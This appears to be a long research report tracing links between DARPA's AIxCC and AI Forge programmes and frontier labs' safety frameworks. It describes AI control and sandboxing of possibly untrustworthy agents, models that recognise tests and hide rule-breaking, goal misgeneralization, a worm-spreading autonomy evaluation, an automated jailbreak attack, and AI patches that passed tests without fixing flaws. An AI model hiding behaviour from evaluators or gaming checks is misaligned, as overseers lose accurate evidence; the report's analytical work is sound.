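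The change is evidence that a partnership with DARPA affected OpenAI's rules, or at least gave the lab a convenient explanation for changing them. But it came seven months before the semifinal, so it cannot have been a response to the contest's results. It also loosened a restriction on customers, and did not concern how OpenAI tests a model or decides to release it.

No lab is known to have changed a cyber capability threshold, a test or a release rule because of AIxCC. The most prominent release decision about cyber risk came in April 2026, when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gave access to selected defenders. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the decision to the model's ability to find and exploit flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The announcement mentions DARPA's 2016 Cyber Grand Challenge as a milestone but does not mention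 AIxCC. In October 2026, Anthropic expanded a separate scheme that gives verified security professionals access to its most capable models with fewer blocks.

### Why the labs expanded their cyber-defence work

The labs took part in AIxCC and did much more cyber-defence work afterwards, but this does not establish that the programme shaped their safety practice. Their models were also improving rapidly at hacking, which would have given them a reason to expand this work anyway.

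Anthropic was already interested before the final. Axios' *Anthropic pits Claude AI model against human hackers* (2025), published three days before DARPA announced the winner, describes Claude's performance in hacking contests. Logan Graham, who leads the company's Frontier Red Team, expected models to improve greatly at such tasks "in the very near future". Claude did improve greatly on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. The share it solved within ten attempts rose from 35.9 per cent for a model released in February 2025 to 76.5 per cent for Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic describes Claude's earlier hacking skills as by-products of making a generally useful assistant, and explains Mythos Preview's strength the same way.

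The models could also patch many of the planted flaws without the teams' elaborate systems. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws. Using a model from the time of the contest, it correctly patched 33. Another 20 patches passed the automatic tests but failed human inspection. Some capped the number of times a loop could run instead of fixing the mistake that made it endless. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a system that reliably applied basic techniques would have finished in the top three.

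Progress since then has been much faster. Anthropic's May 2026 update to *Project Glasswing* reports that the company and about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities with Mythos Preview. The partners had more time and money, so the comparison with AIxCC's 18 is unfair, but it shows why a lab would worry about releasing the model. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models had beaten the most difficult simulated network built by Britain's AI Security Institute.

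Progress in the models themselves explains the restricted releases better than AIxCC does. Even if DARPA had never held the contest, Anthropic would still have had a model that could find thousands of flaws, and the same reason to restrict it. The contest alone would hardly have persuaded a lab to withhold a model if the models had stopped improving in 2024.

Using only generally available models, MDASH scored 88.45 per cent on CyberGym, a test based on real vulnerabilities, about five points above the next entry. Microsoft credits much of this result to the system around the models, where Team Atlanta's experience mattered. The company has a product to promote, but the contest partly supports its view, because the teams' systems correctly patched 16 flaws that simpler agents could not.

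DARPA's emphasis on patching also looks well judged. Anthropic has found that progress now depends on how fast people can verify, disclose and patch the flaws that AI finds. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested OpenAI and Anthropic models on six difficult vulnerabilities and found that few of the patches were complete. The labs could have learned the importance of patching from AIxCC, but they would also have learned it as soon as they sent maintainers thousands of bug reports.

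### Secure software and safe AI

As with Anthropic's proofs, using AI to secure software does not make the AI itself safe. A model that fixes a flaw in Wireshark is no less likely to help a criminal or ignore its instructions. Training a model to find flaws can even increase the danger, because attackers need the same skill. AIxCC required only an input that triggers the flaw, which usually causes a crash and is not a working attack. Kim's group at Microsoft is now trying to build working attacks automatically, partly to test whether patches hold. Anthropic avoided training Sonnet 4.5 on work that clearly favours attackers, such as writing malware.

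The two aims overlap in access schemes for defenders. Giving a dangerous model to defenders first is a safeguard, because they can fix many flaws before attackers have a similar model. Tools from AIxCC could make this safeguard more effective by helping defenders patch faster, but that would not show that AIxCC had changed a lab's rules for releasing a model.

Microsoft scans some of its software, such as Windows, with MDASH before release. A method with roots in a DARPA contest has therefore become part of a release procedure, though not one for AI models. Kim's team also supplied data and advice for training Microsoft's first cybersecurity model. Microsoft's *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH* reports that the company's AI red team evaluated that model, but nothing suggests that the evaluation came from AIxCC.

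### Grades for the four partners

| Company | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Built MDASH on Team Atlanta's lessons | Reuse |
| Google | Chose a test target because of Team Atlanta's discovery | Reuse |
| Anthropic | Gave credits to the finalists and later cited the contest | Common funding |
| OpenAI | Gave credits to the finalists and later worked with Trail of Bits | Common funding |

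Google's grade is much weaker than Microsoft's because it rests on a single finding that affected one experiment. Anthropic's is borderline. The company cited the contest's results to argue for more defensive work, but its own tests and the attacks it had seen supported the same conclusion. Microsoft's grade would rise to "adoption" if the company used MDASH to check the safeguards around a new model and considered the result when releasing it.

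The labs' influence on AIxCC is easier to establish. About 94 per cent of the finalists' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and most of the systems relied on language models to find flaws that fuzzing missed. This report therefore grades the links from both companies to DARPA's programme as "reuse".

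## AI control and the AI Forge programme

DARPA defines AI control broadly, as techniques for building AI systems that reliably carry out human intent. In DARPA's *AI Forge*, the June 2026 report that set the programme's first research challenges, control covers specifying goals, preventing unintended behaviour, correcting a system quickly, and extending human oversight as systems become more capable. Under this definition, training a model to understand its instructions better is a form of control.

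Civilian safety researchers often use "control" in a narrower sense. In Clymer and colleagues' control argument, a system is safe because the safeguards around it would prevent a catastrophe. The argument has to hold even if the model would try to cause harm, so it cannot depend on the developer having trained the model well.

Suppose a company lets an AI agent run its payroll. Teaching the agent to ask about ambiguous instructions is control in DARPA's sense but not in the narrow one, because a dishonest agent would not ask. Requiring a person to approve every payment above $10,000 is control in both senses. DARPA's sandboxing challenge comes close to the narrow sense. In it, DARPA tells researchers to assume that an agent may be untrustworthy, because its learned goals may differ from its operator's.

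### From policy memos to the AI Action Plan

AI Forge carries out a recommendation in the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025. Several civilian groups had already asked for similar research. In March 2025, during the White House's public comment period, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) urged civilian and defence agencies to fund research on the security and reliability of AI models. The Institute for Progress (2025), a think tank, proposed an interpretability project that defence agencies could coordinate and that would be as ambitious as the Human Genome Project. It also wanted the Pentagon, DARPA and the National Science Foundation (NSF) to run a joint challenge on using AI for formal verification.

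The Institute for Progress argued that models had become far more capable without equivalent progress in robustness, interpretability and verification, because companies were concentrating on commercial uses. DARPA now gives much the same reason for AI Forge.

In *AI Dominance Requires Interpretability and Standards for Transparency and Security* (2025), David Bau, Tom McGrath and colleagues asked DARPA and other agencies for sustained funding of interpretability research and proposed a government working group on standards for "interpretability and control". DARPA's XAI programme had funded Bau's earlier research on labelling neurons, and McGrath had worked at Google DeepMind.

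The proposal most like AI Forge came in June 2025, when the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, published the memo *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025). It recommended a research consortium of government, AI companies and universities, led jointly by DARPA and NSF. Jam Kraprayoon was also a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, so the two organisations' proposals were not entirely independent.

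The Action Plan, which followed about six weeks later, recommended a programme led by DARPA, in collaboration with the NSF and CAISI at the Department of Commerce, to advance interpretability, control and adversarial robustness. Breaking Defense quotes the plan's reasoning that developers "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output", which makes advanced AI hard to use where lives are at stake.

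In the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *IAPS Researchers React*, Joe O'Brien welcomed the DARPA programme but wanted it to cover subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions between AI agents. The following June, one of AI Forge's challenges was about defending groups of agents against an attacker who has taken over some of them. O'Brien may have had some influence on this choice, but by 2026 the subject was an obvious one to include.

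### The research challenges

In January 2026, DARPA brought together eight frontier companies, more than 15 chief AI officers from defence and intelligence agencies, and other officials to agree on the most important problems. DARPA did not name the companies in its report, but the programme's manager, Matthew Marge, described them as collaborators on it in a letter to universities. DARPA also drew on the Action Plan and on conversations with the people who wrote it.

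The first cycle had 15 challenges. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security*, the home page of the programme's website, lists nine for the second cycle, with assurance as a fourth area:

| Area | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Causes of model behaviour; failures after many steps; automated explanations; agents' decisions; evaluation of AI for science | Predicting failures; establishing their causes |
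| Control | Steerable models; origins of components; sandboxes; intervention during use; evaluations that predict performance | Enforcing authorised limits; steerability as objectives change; control of autonomous research |
| Adversarial robustness | Corrupted training data; adaptive attackers; groups of agents; systems that keep learning; benchmarks | Withstanding adaptive attackers; continuing after a compromise |
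| Assurance | No separate area | Checking scientific results beyond human expertise; justifying trust in a system over time |

The new area mostly regroups earlier topics. In the first cycle, DARPA had placed the evaluation of scientific AI under interpretability and had described one of the control challenges as providing evidence for an assurance case. A bigger change is the challenge on controlling autonomous research, which resembles the labs' concern about models that automate AI research, though DARPA may also have other kinds of research in mind.

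The sandboxing challenge illustrates the trade-offs that DARPA wants researchers to study. A sandbox limits what an agent can do, but checking every action before it happens could make the agent too slow. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions and each check takes two seconds. Checking them all adds about 33 minutes. If only 20 actions are high-stakes and the agent waits for approval only on those, the delay falls to 40 seconds. An auditor could afterwards review each of the other 980 actions with a probability of 5 per cent. If ten of them were harmful, the chance of catching at least one would be

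1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

and the harm would already have happened. The scheme therefore depends on recognising high-stakes actions in advance.

Military needs also shape the challenges. An agent that handles secret and unclassified files must not leak information from one to the other, and interventions must not disrupt a fast-moving mission. DARPA holds that the operational benefits of systems that keep learning in use outweigh the risks, and it asks researchers to make such learning secure. A civilian lab could reasonably decide not to release such a model.

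### Who runs AI Forge and what companies get

DARPA leads the programme and NSF co-leads it. CAISI, which has since become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is a close partner. GovSignals' *About AI Forge* also lists the Army, Navy, Air Force, Cyber Command and IARPA among the government sponsors.

The nonprofit Riverside Research handles the competition. It publishes the call and passes universities' submissions to a Governing Council, which picks some teams to present their ideas at a "Pitch Day". The council then chooses the winners, and Riverside Research negotiates their subcontracts. Each project runs for 12 months, and DARPA plans new calls about every six months.

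Companies sit on a Scientific Advisory Board, and Marge lists "company liaisons" as part of the programme's governance. It is unclear whether companies vote on which projects to fund, but they may see much of the research in advance. DARPA's *AI Forge Program* (2026), the request for information that opened the programme to universities, warned that the agency might share their responses with company representatives.

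According to Marge's diagram of the programme, companies provide computing power and credits for using their models. In return they appear to get intellectual property, early software releases, access to a pool of talent and DARPA's help with clearances for secure facilities. The intellectual property may give them little advantage over outsiders, because DARPA wants projects to use permissive open-source licences, preferably Apache 2.0.

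DARPA also tells companies that taking part can increase their "national security credibility" and let them help shape how future AI systems are verified. A company could join for these reasons without intending to change how it tests its own models.

DARPA told universities to expect projects costing between $750,000 and $3 million, or more. It capped first-cycle projects at $1.5 million each, including labour and overheads but not computing. Funding one project at the cap for each of the 15 challenges would have cost $22.5 million. DARPA expected to make only "several" awards a year, which would probably leave many of the challenges without a project in the first year.

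### What AI Forge had produced by December 2026

DARPA launched the programme publicly on 1 June 2026 and gave universities three weeks to describe their capabilities. Each university could submit only one response, and DARPA received nearly 130. GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum* shows that the first cycle had closed by late August.

At that point the programme's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published outcomes. In late October, DARPA's page still listed no winners. In late November, the programme's website listed the challenges for the second cycle but still gave 23 October as the date when a schedule would be published.

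No AI Forge award is publicly known as of December 2026. DARPA may have made awards without announcing them, or the website may be out of date, but a 12-month project that began after August would not have finished yet. The programme's public output so far is two sets of research challenges and a list of interested universities. These can show where DARPA's ideas came from, but not yet whether its research has changed anything at a lab.

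### Three terms from civilian research

The control challenges use several terms common in civilian safety research. DARPA's report cites no source for them, so other sources are needed to trace their history.

**Goal misgeneralization** appears in the challenge on steerable models. DARPA distinguishes it from goal misspecification, in which developers reward the wrong thing. Suppose a company trains an agent to delete outdated files. If the reward counts deleted files, the agent may learn to delete useful ones, which is misspecification. If the reward is correct but every outdated file in training has "old" in its name, the agent may learn to delete any file whose name contains those letters. It would then delete a current file called "household budget", which is misgeneralization.

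University researchers and DeepMind published papers on goal misgeneralization in 2022, four years before DARPA's report. In the best-known experiment, an agent learned to play a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right and often ignored it.

**Evaluation awareness** is a model's ability to recognise that someone is testing it. DARPA raises the problem in its challenge on evaluations that predict performance. Suppose an agent breaks its rules in 10 per cent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests out of ten, testers will see a violation rate of only 1 per cent.

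It is unclear who first used the phrase, but the labs were studying the problem before AI Forge's workshop, as in Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They encountered it when checking their own models before release.

**Activation steering** changes a model's internal activity while it is running. DARPA suggests it as one way to correct an agent that has begun to deviate from its operator's intent. In a simple version, researchers record the activity in one layer of the network during cautious answers and during reckless ones, and subtract the second average from the first to get a direction *v*. They then replace the layer's activity *h* with

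*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

where α sets the strength of the change. If α is too small, nothing happens, and if it is too large, the model may produce nonsense.

Civilian researchers developed the language-model version of this method, which DARPA now recommends, and were using it by 2023. DARPA had contributed to the ideas behind it by helping to fund some earlier work on altering a network's internal activity to change its behaviour. In 2018, Bau's group switched units on and off in image generators with support from DARPA's XAI programme.

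### Is DARPA borrowing from civilian safety research?

The argument that it is depends on four premises:

1. Civilian researchers were working on these problems before AI Forge.
2. The people who planned AI Forge had access to that work.
3. AI Forge includes ideas that DARPA's earlier programmes lacked.
4. DARPA took those ideas from civilian research and did not reach them independently.

The dates establish the first premise for all three terms. The second premise also holds, because frontier companies took part in the workshop and DARPA consulted the people who wrote the Action Plan. They had received public submissions from civilian safety groups, but there is no evidence of how closely they read them.

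The third premise is only partly true. XAI had dealt with explanation, GARD with resistance to attack, and HACMS with containing untrusted software. But in those programmes the danger came from an attacker or from a machine that its users misunderstood. AI Forge adds the possibility that a system has learned the wrong goals and will hide them, and DARPA wants evaluations that probe for "deception and goal drift". This is the labs' concern with misalignment, and it has no clear precedent in the DARPA programmes described so far.

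The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. DARPA is unlikely to have discovered independently that modern agents pursue unintended goals. It could have noticed this by watching them, as the labs did, but the labs had been building and studying these agents for years, and DARPA asked them what mattered. Its use of the term "goal misgeneralization" also suggests borrowing, because a group that discovered the problem by itself would be unlikely to choose that name.

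The programme's structure offers a second possible case of borrowing:

| | Kraprayoon's proposal, June 2025 | AI Forge, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | DARPA and NSF jointly | DARPA leads, NSF co-leads |
| Companies provide | Model access, computing credits, engineers' expertise | Model credits, computing, advice |
| Universities provide | Researchers and facilities | Teams that lead the projects |
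| Companies receive | Shared intellectual property, early access to results, publicly funded help with their problems | Intellectual property, early software releases, access to talent |

The memo preceded AI Forge and strikingly resembles it, but this does not prove that it influenced the programme. The White House may have settled on the programme before the memo appeared, and DARPA and NSF are natural choices for such research. The labs had already given model credits to teams in DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, and both Kraprayoon and the planners of AI Forge could have drawn on that contest.

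Another memo drew on both civilian labs and DARPA. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* recommended that DARPA and NSF fund interpretability research, and relied heavily on work from Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Its acknowledgements include Lee Sharkey, lead author of the review of open problems that Bau and several lab researchers co-wrote. But the memo also cited DARPA's SABER programme as an example of the kind of red teaming it wanted, so civilian advocates were asking DARPA to extend its existing work.

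DARPA can also point out that it funded research on trustworthy AI long before any of these memos. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* reports that, starting in 2018, the agency invested more than $2 billion in AI through its AI Next campaign, which included work on explanation and assurance. A later initiative, AI Forward, concentrated on trustworthiness, and Bau and colleagues named it as a possible source of funding for interpretability. This history is good evidence against the view that DARPA got its interest in assurance from the labs, but it does not explain why AI Forge is concerned with models that deceive their testers.

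The programme's stated aims are to influence others' research rather than borrow from it. DARPA wants to make neglected research less risky for companies, so that they will invest in it themselves, and to steer the wider AI community towards military needs. These aims do not show that DARPA has had this influence, and the companies helped to choose the research. If a company later invests in a problem that its own staff raised at the workshop, DARPA may have encouraged the investment, but the idea came from the company.

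Some people in the civilian safety community see AI Forge as a way for their research to reach the military. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, shares Marge's letter and calls the programme a crucial step towards government and military use of alignment research. This is one group's opinion, but it fits the other evidence.

DARPA has probably borrowed much of its thinking about AI control from civilian safety research. The case for this is strongest for untrustworthy agents and tests that models can recognise. It is weaker for the programme's structure, which has a precedent at DARPA, and weakest for interpretability and robustness as general subjects. Programmes before AI Forge may not have borrowed in the same way, since most of them began before the labs had much safety research to offer.

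### What influence on the labs would look like

Suppose an AI Forge team builds a sandbox and releases the code. A lab that runs its own agents in the sandbox would be reusing a DARPA-funded result. If the lab then decides a model is safe to release because the agent failed to escape, the sandbox has become part of a safety procedure, and the grade rises to "adoption". Dependence would require evidence that, without the sandbox, the lab would have released the model with weaker safeguards or not at all.

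If a company with a military contract used the sandbox only in a version of its model for a classified network, that would count as adoption only for that version. DARPA would consider this a success, because the purpose of AI Forge is to produce secure systems for the military, though safety practice for the lab's other users might not change.

DARPA's research could also influence the labs through CAISI, which tests frontier models under agreements with the companies. If CAISI adopted a benchmark from AI Forge and a lab strengthened a safeguard after a poor result, DARPA's research would have influenced that safeguard indirectly.

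The workshop makes later influence harder to detect. A company that starts work on tests that models cannot recognise as tests may be following AI Forge's agenda or continuing its own. Comparing the new work with what the company published before January 2026 would help show which. If a lab adopted DARPA's specific tests for leaks between classification levels, that would be stronger evidence of influence, because a company that sells mainly to the public had little reason to develop them.

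### Grades for AI Forge

The link from frontier labs to AI Forge is graded "contact" because lab staff helped to set the programme's agenda at the workshop. The grade probably understates the companies' influence, since the scale measures the use of particular results, and an agenda can affect years of funding without using any. The grade would rise to "common funding" once a company's credits and DARPA's money supported the same team, and to "reuse" if that team ran its experiments on the company's model.

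The link from AI Forge to the labs is also graded "contact", based on the same workshop. Both grades apply to the eight companies as a group. Because the companies are unnamed, AI Forge provides no basis for grading Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind individually. The think tanks that proposed similar programmes get no grade because they are not frontier labs, although they may have influenced AI Forge as much as the companies did.

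## Where the labs' safety frameworks come from

A lab that had built a DARPA-funded method into its safety procedures might credit it in its frontier safety framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published several versions of their frameworks since 2023. No mention of DARPA or its programmes has turned up in them, although they credit many other outside sources.

### Which sources the frameworks name

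Anthropic published the first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed in December. The first version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* came out in May 2024. The table compares these with three later versions: OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

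| Framework | Mentions of DARPA or its programmes | Main outside sources, and what the lab credits or uses them for |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 1.0, September 2023 | 0 | Biosafety levels (structure); the evaluator ARC Evals (general approach, tests of autonomy); a RAND report (security); White House commitments (existing safeguards); intelligence-agency standards (future security) |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | 0 | RAND, twice (level of security); safety cases (judging tests and safeguards) |
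| OpenAI, beta version, December 2023 | 0 | White House commitments (safety and security); responsible scaling policies (similar work elsewhere) |
| OpenAI, version 2, April 2025 | 0 | Anthropic (format of reports); Meta (criteria for choosing risks); the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and the US government (feedback); NIST and ISO standards (security) |
| Google DeepMind, version 1.0, May 2024 | Not counted | UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI (general approach) |
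| Google DeepMind, version 3.1, April 2026 | 0 in the overview and the section on managing risk | The same four and the Frontier Model Forum (general approach) |

These counts come from reading the documents, so a machine search might find a name a reader missed. The counts leave out the versions in between and the later sections of DeepMind's 2026 framework.

The table covers policies but not system cards, which is a larger gap. A DARPA-funded test could have informed a release without appearing in the policy, because the policies mostly describe kinds of test and leave the details to other documents. They also refer to methods that the labs explain elsewhere. For example, Anthropic promises to keep filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", and any earlier research that method drew on would appear in the technical paper about it.

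### Biosafety levels and ARC Evals

Anthropic loosely based the structure of its first policy on the US government's biosafety levels, which require stricter precautions for more dangerous biological materials. Its "AI safety levels" worked the same way. Level 2 covered models with early signs of dangerous abilities, including those available at the time. Level 3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or that showed some ability to operate autonomously. The company promised to pause training if a model was about to reach a level for which its precautions were not ready. It acknowledged that the comparison was imperfect, because the highest biosafety levels deal with known pathogens, while the higher AI levels dealt with systems nobody had built.

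The idea of a company policy based on such thresholds came from ARC Evals, a non-profit evaluator that has since become METR. Anthropic, in announcing its policy, credits ARC Evals with creating the broader framework that "inspired our approach". METR also dates the concept to its own work in 2023. Because Anthropic and METR agree, this origin is much better documented than most of the links between DARPA and the labs.

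ARC Evals also helped to develop a specific test. Anthropic's first policy lists five sample tasks for measuring whether a model could survive and spread without human help, each of which would take a human expert between two and eight hours. In one, the model has to write a simple worm that installs copies of an AI agent on badly protected computers. A model passes a task if it succeeds at least once in ten attempts, and it reaches the threshold if it passes at least half the tasks. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of success on each independent attempt, its chance of passing a task is

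1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

The test therefore counts abilities that are still unreliable. Anthropic's reason was that developers could probably improve a 10 per cent success rate easily.

This work would be graded "adoption" if ARC Evals had done it under a DARPA contract, because the public record shows which test ARC Evals helped to develop and which decision depended on the result. No comparable evidence is known for any DARPA programme.

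Other details of the first policy have no stated outside source. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold during training. Effective compute is the amount of computing that would have produced the same model without improvements in training methods. The company also aimed to set its tests to give warning at one-sixth of the dangerous level. For example, if a model becomes dangerous at 600 units of effective compute, the tests should give warning at 100. If a test at 99 units finds nothing, the next one comes at 396, still below 600. If the company tested only at every eightfold increase, the next test would come at 792, after the model had become dangerous.

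OpenAI's first framework, three months later, also used effective compute but called for new tests after a twofold increase. OpenAI praised other organisations for publishing responsible scaling policies, so it knew of Anthropic's approach. It may have taken the measure from Anthropic, or both companies may have taken it from earlier research on how models improve with scale. Either way, there is no sign of influence from DARPA, whose programmes measured very different things, such as how much accuracy a defence restored.

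### How the frameworks changed

Most of the changes that Anthropic explains came from its experience of using the policy. Anthropic (2026), the company's record of its revisions, describes several lapses in the first year. One round of tests finished three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company found that testing every three months led to rushed work, so it extended the interval to six months. It also dropped the sixfold margin, because nobody could yet predict precisely how much more training would make a model dangerous.

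Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, made for a different reason. Anthropic had come to think that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It therefore separated what it would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. This argument concerns competition between companies and does not obviously draw on assurance research.

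The frameworks have also moved closer to safety engineering. In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic drew on safety cases for its rules on judging tests and safeguards. It has since found fixed lists of controls "overly rigid" for future models, and now recommends that developers make a strong argument that a model is safe. DeepMind requires a safety case when it assesses any model that reaches a "critical capability level", its term for a threshold of severe risk. DARPA's CLARISSA team also criticised checklists, but the labs could have taken that criticism from the British tradition of safety cases.

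OpenAI and DeepMind acknowledge taking ideas from other companies. OpenAI notes that its separate reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped shape its five criteria for deciding which risks to track. One of these criteria is that the harm must be "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way or on the same scale with the tools of about 2021. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024) describes DeepMind's framework as building on the company's own research into dangerous capabilities and as part of "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for this kind of policy.

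The latest version of DeepMind's safety framework shows how a lab's own research can become a rule. It includes a capability level for "stealth and situational awareness", the two abilities that Phuong and colleagues tested in their 2025 safety case on scheming. DeepMind may have chosen the level for other reasons too, but the match is specific and the researchers worked for the company. A DARPA result would have to match a lab's framework just as specifically to count as adopted.

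### Techniques that carry no credit

The labs are much less careful to credit the techniques they use. An appendix to OpenAI's 2025 framework lists possible safeguards, including adversarial training, activation steering, sandboxes and AI monitors that supervise agents. It cites no research for any of them, so some could draw on DARPA-funded work without the text showing it.

Activation steering is the most interesting possible case of DARPA influence, because DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) programme had helped to fund earlier experiments of this kind on image generators. OpenAI listed the technique in its published rules in April 2025, fourteen months before DARPA suggested it to AI Forge researchers, so AI Forge cannot be the source of OpenAI's entry. The XAI experiments could still have influenced OpenAI, but only through several later steps that other people took and funded.

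Adversarial training is a weaker candidate, because its best-known form predates GARD and had no acknowledged DARPA funding. Sandboxes are weaker still, because although HACMS demonstrated that untrusted software could be contained, isolating programs was standard practice in computing long before. OpenAI also describes its list as illustrative, so even a proven link between DARPA and one of the techniques would count as adoption only if OpenAI had relied on that technique for a release.

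Labs credit even their competitors for the structure of their frameworks, so they would probably have mentioned DARPA if it had a real influence on that structure. They seldom credit anyone for techniques. The lack of any mention of DARPA is therefore fairly good evidence that it did not shape the frameworks' structure, but almost no evidence about whether it influenced the methods used within them.

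Embarrassment about military links could also explain the silence, but this is unlikely in Anthropic's case. Its first policy suggests that future models may need the kind of secure rooms that intelligence agencies use, with software protected to the standard for top-secret information. It also credits RAND, a research organisation with a long history of defence work. A company that wanted to hide the security establishment's influence would probably have left these out.

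### Commitments to governments

Leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in July 2023, and these affected their first safety frameworks. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards for existing models overlapped substantially with the commitments. It also repeated a promise to treat model weights as core intellectual property and protect them from insiders. OpenAI described its framework as one more way of meeting the commitments.

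Arati Prabhakar, who led the White House science office at the time, had been DARPA's director while the agency was running HACMS and planning XAI. This is the most direct personal connection between DARPA and the commitments, but it is unclear how much Prabhakar contributed to their wording. Protecting valuable files from dishonest employees is ordinary corporate security and seems unlikely to have come from any of the DARPA programmes described so far.

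At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to evaluate their models for severe risks and reduce those risks where necessary. METR notes that three of them, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already published frameworks. The Seoul commitments therefore cannot have led to those frameworks, although Google DeepMind (2025) called the commitments an important step when it published the second version of its framework. They probably mainly affected the other thirteen companies.

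Governments then turned the practice into law. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the companies' frameworks were a foundation for California's Senate Bill 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. OpenAI (2026) has since published an additional framework explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules, but still uses its Preparedness Framework as the basis for managing the most serious risks. DARPA has no known role in how the idea moved from a small non-profit into company policy and then into legislation.

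DARPA's research is more likely to reach the companies through their testing agreements with CAISI, and the labs' policies allow such tests. OpenAI promised in 2023 to keep giving the government access to its models for red teaming, and its 2025 framework allows for feedback from the US government "and its partners", which is broad enough to include DARPA. It is unclear whether CAISI has used a DARPA-funded method in these tests. AI Forge has no results yet, so any such method would probably come from an older programme such as AIQ or GARD.

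It is also unclear whether DARPA had any part in the December 2026 accord on outside auditors. The labs were interested in audits before the accord. OpenAI's 2023 framework required qualified third parties to audit its tests, and Anthropic's first policy proposed external audits for its most dangerous future models. By July 2026, Anthropic required an outside review whenever a report on its most capable models left out so much that readers could not judge the risk. The company called this an experiment because there were no well-established organisations or procedures for such reviews.

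### Researchers who moved to the labs

OpenAI has the most plausible personal links to DARPA's research. Aleksander Mądry, whose 2020 paper with Tramèr and colleagues acknowledges a DARPA contract, later joined OpenAI and reportedly became the first head of its Preparedness team. OpenAI made that team responsible for maintaining its first framework and running the tests in it. If he did lead the team, his career closely resembles the earlier hypothetical case of the DARPA-funded student.

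The 2020 paper that DARPA supported concerns adaptive attacks, and OpenAI's framework applies a similar principle. OpenAI's testers try to measure everything a determined adversary could get out of a model, and may use a special version that almost never refuses. But this is a general approach to testing, and DARPA had already asked for adaptive attackers when it planned GARD in 2019. OpenAI's framework contains no sign of a particular method from the paper.

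Zico Kolter reportedly joined OpenAI's board and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, the committee can review release decisions and the board can reverse them. Kolter's DARPA-supported 2023 paper with Fredrikson and others describes how to automatically find text that makes language models comply with harmful requests. A lab could run this attack against its own models, and OpenAI's framework lists public benchmarks of such attacks as one way to measure a safeguard. It is unclear whether any benchmark OpenAI uses includes Kolter's attack. If one does, that would be reuse of a DARPA-funded result, and possibly adoption.

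The careers of Mądry and Kolter don't show that DARPA changed OpenAI's rules. Both had many other sponsors, and both were leading researchers in a field that OpenAI would have recruited from anyway. Kolter also has an oversight role, so even if he strongly influenced a release decision, the design of the tests might not change.

Moves by DARPA's own staff are harder to trace. Given the size of the staff and their short terms, at least 20 programme managers probably leave each year on average, and over a decade some must have gone to technology companies. Kathleen Fisher's move to ARIA shows that a former manager can take a programme's ideas into civilian AI safety. It is unclear whether any former manager has helped to write a frontier lab's safety framework.

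### Nuclear tests and military contracts

Other parts of the US government have influenced the labs in ways that are easy to mistake for DARPA's influence. In 2025, for example, OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats from its main list of risks to a list for further research, partly because nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside a classified context". The company therefore planned to consult US national security officials on how to assess the danger.

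The Energy Department is responsible for designing and maintaining US nuclear warheads, so it has the knowledge to assess a model's answers about nuclear weapons. Its officials can recognise a dangerous answer that an AI lab's own staff might think harmless, without telling the lab what makes it dangerous. When a lab tests a model's nuclear knowledge with the department, any influence on the lab's safeguards comes from the weapons laboratories' expertise, not from DARPA's research.

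RAND's influence on Anthropic is better documented. When Anthropic wrote its first security rules, it consulted the RAND researchers behind a report on protecting model weights. Its current policy recommends security roughly equivalent to RAND's level 4 for models that could help a well-funded team develop new biological weapons, or that could largely automate AI research. Outside security research clearly entered a safety framework here, but nothing indicates that DARPA paid for the report, and RAND's other defence contracts would not make it a DARPA result.

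The Pentagon also became a customer of frontier labs, awarding them contracts in 2025. In 2026 it had a dispute with Anthropic over the limits the company places on how customers may use its models. Such disputes put pressure on a lab to change its rules, because a large customer can threaten to take its business elsewhere. Work with the military can lead a company to rewrite its terms, as it did in 2024 when OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses.

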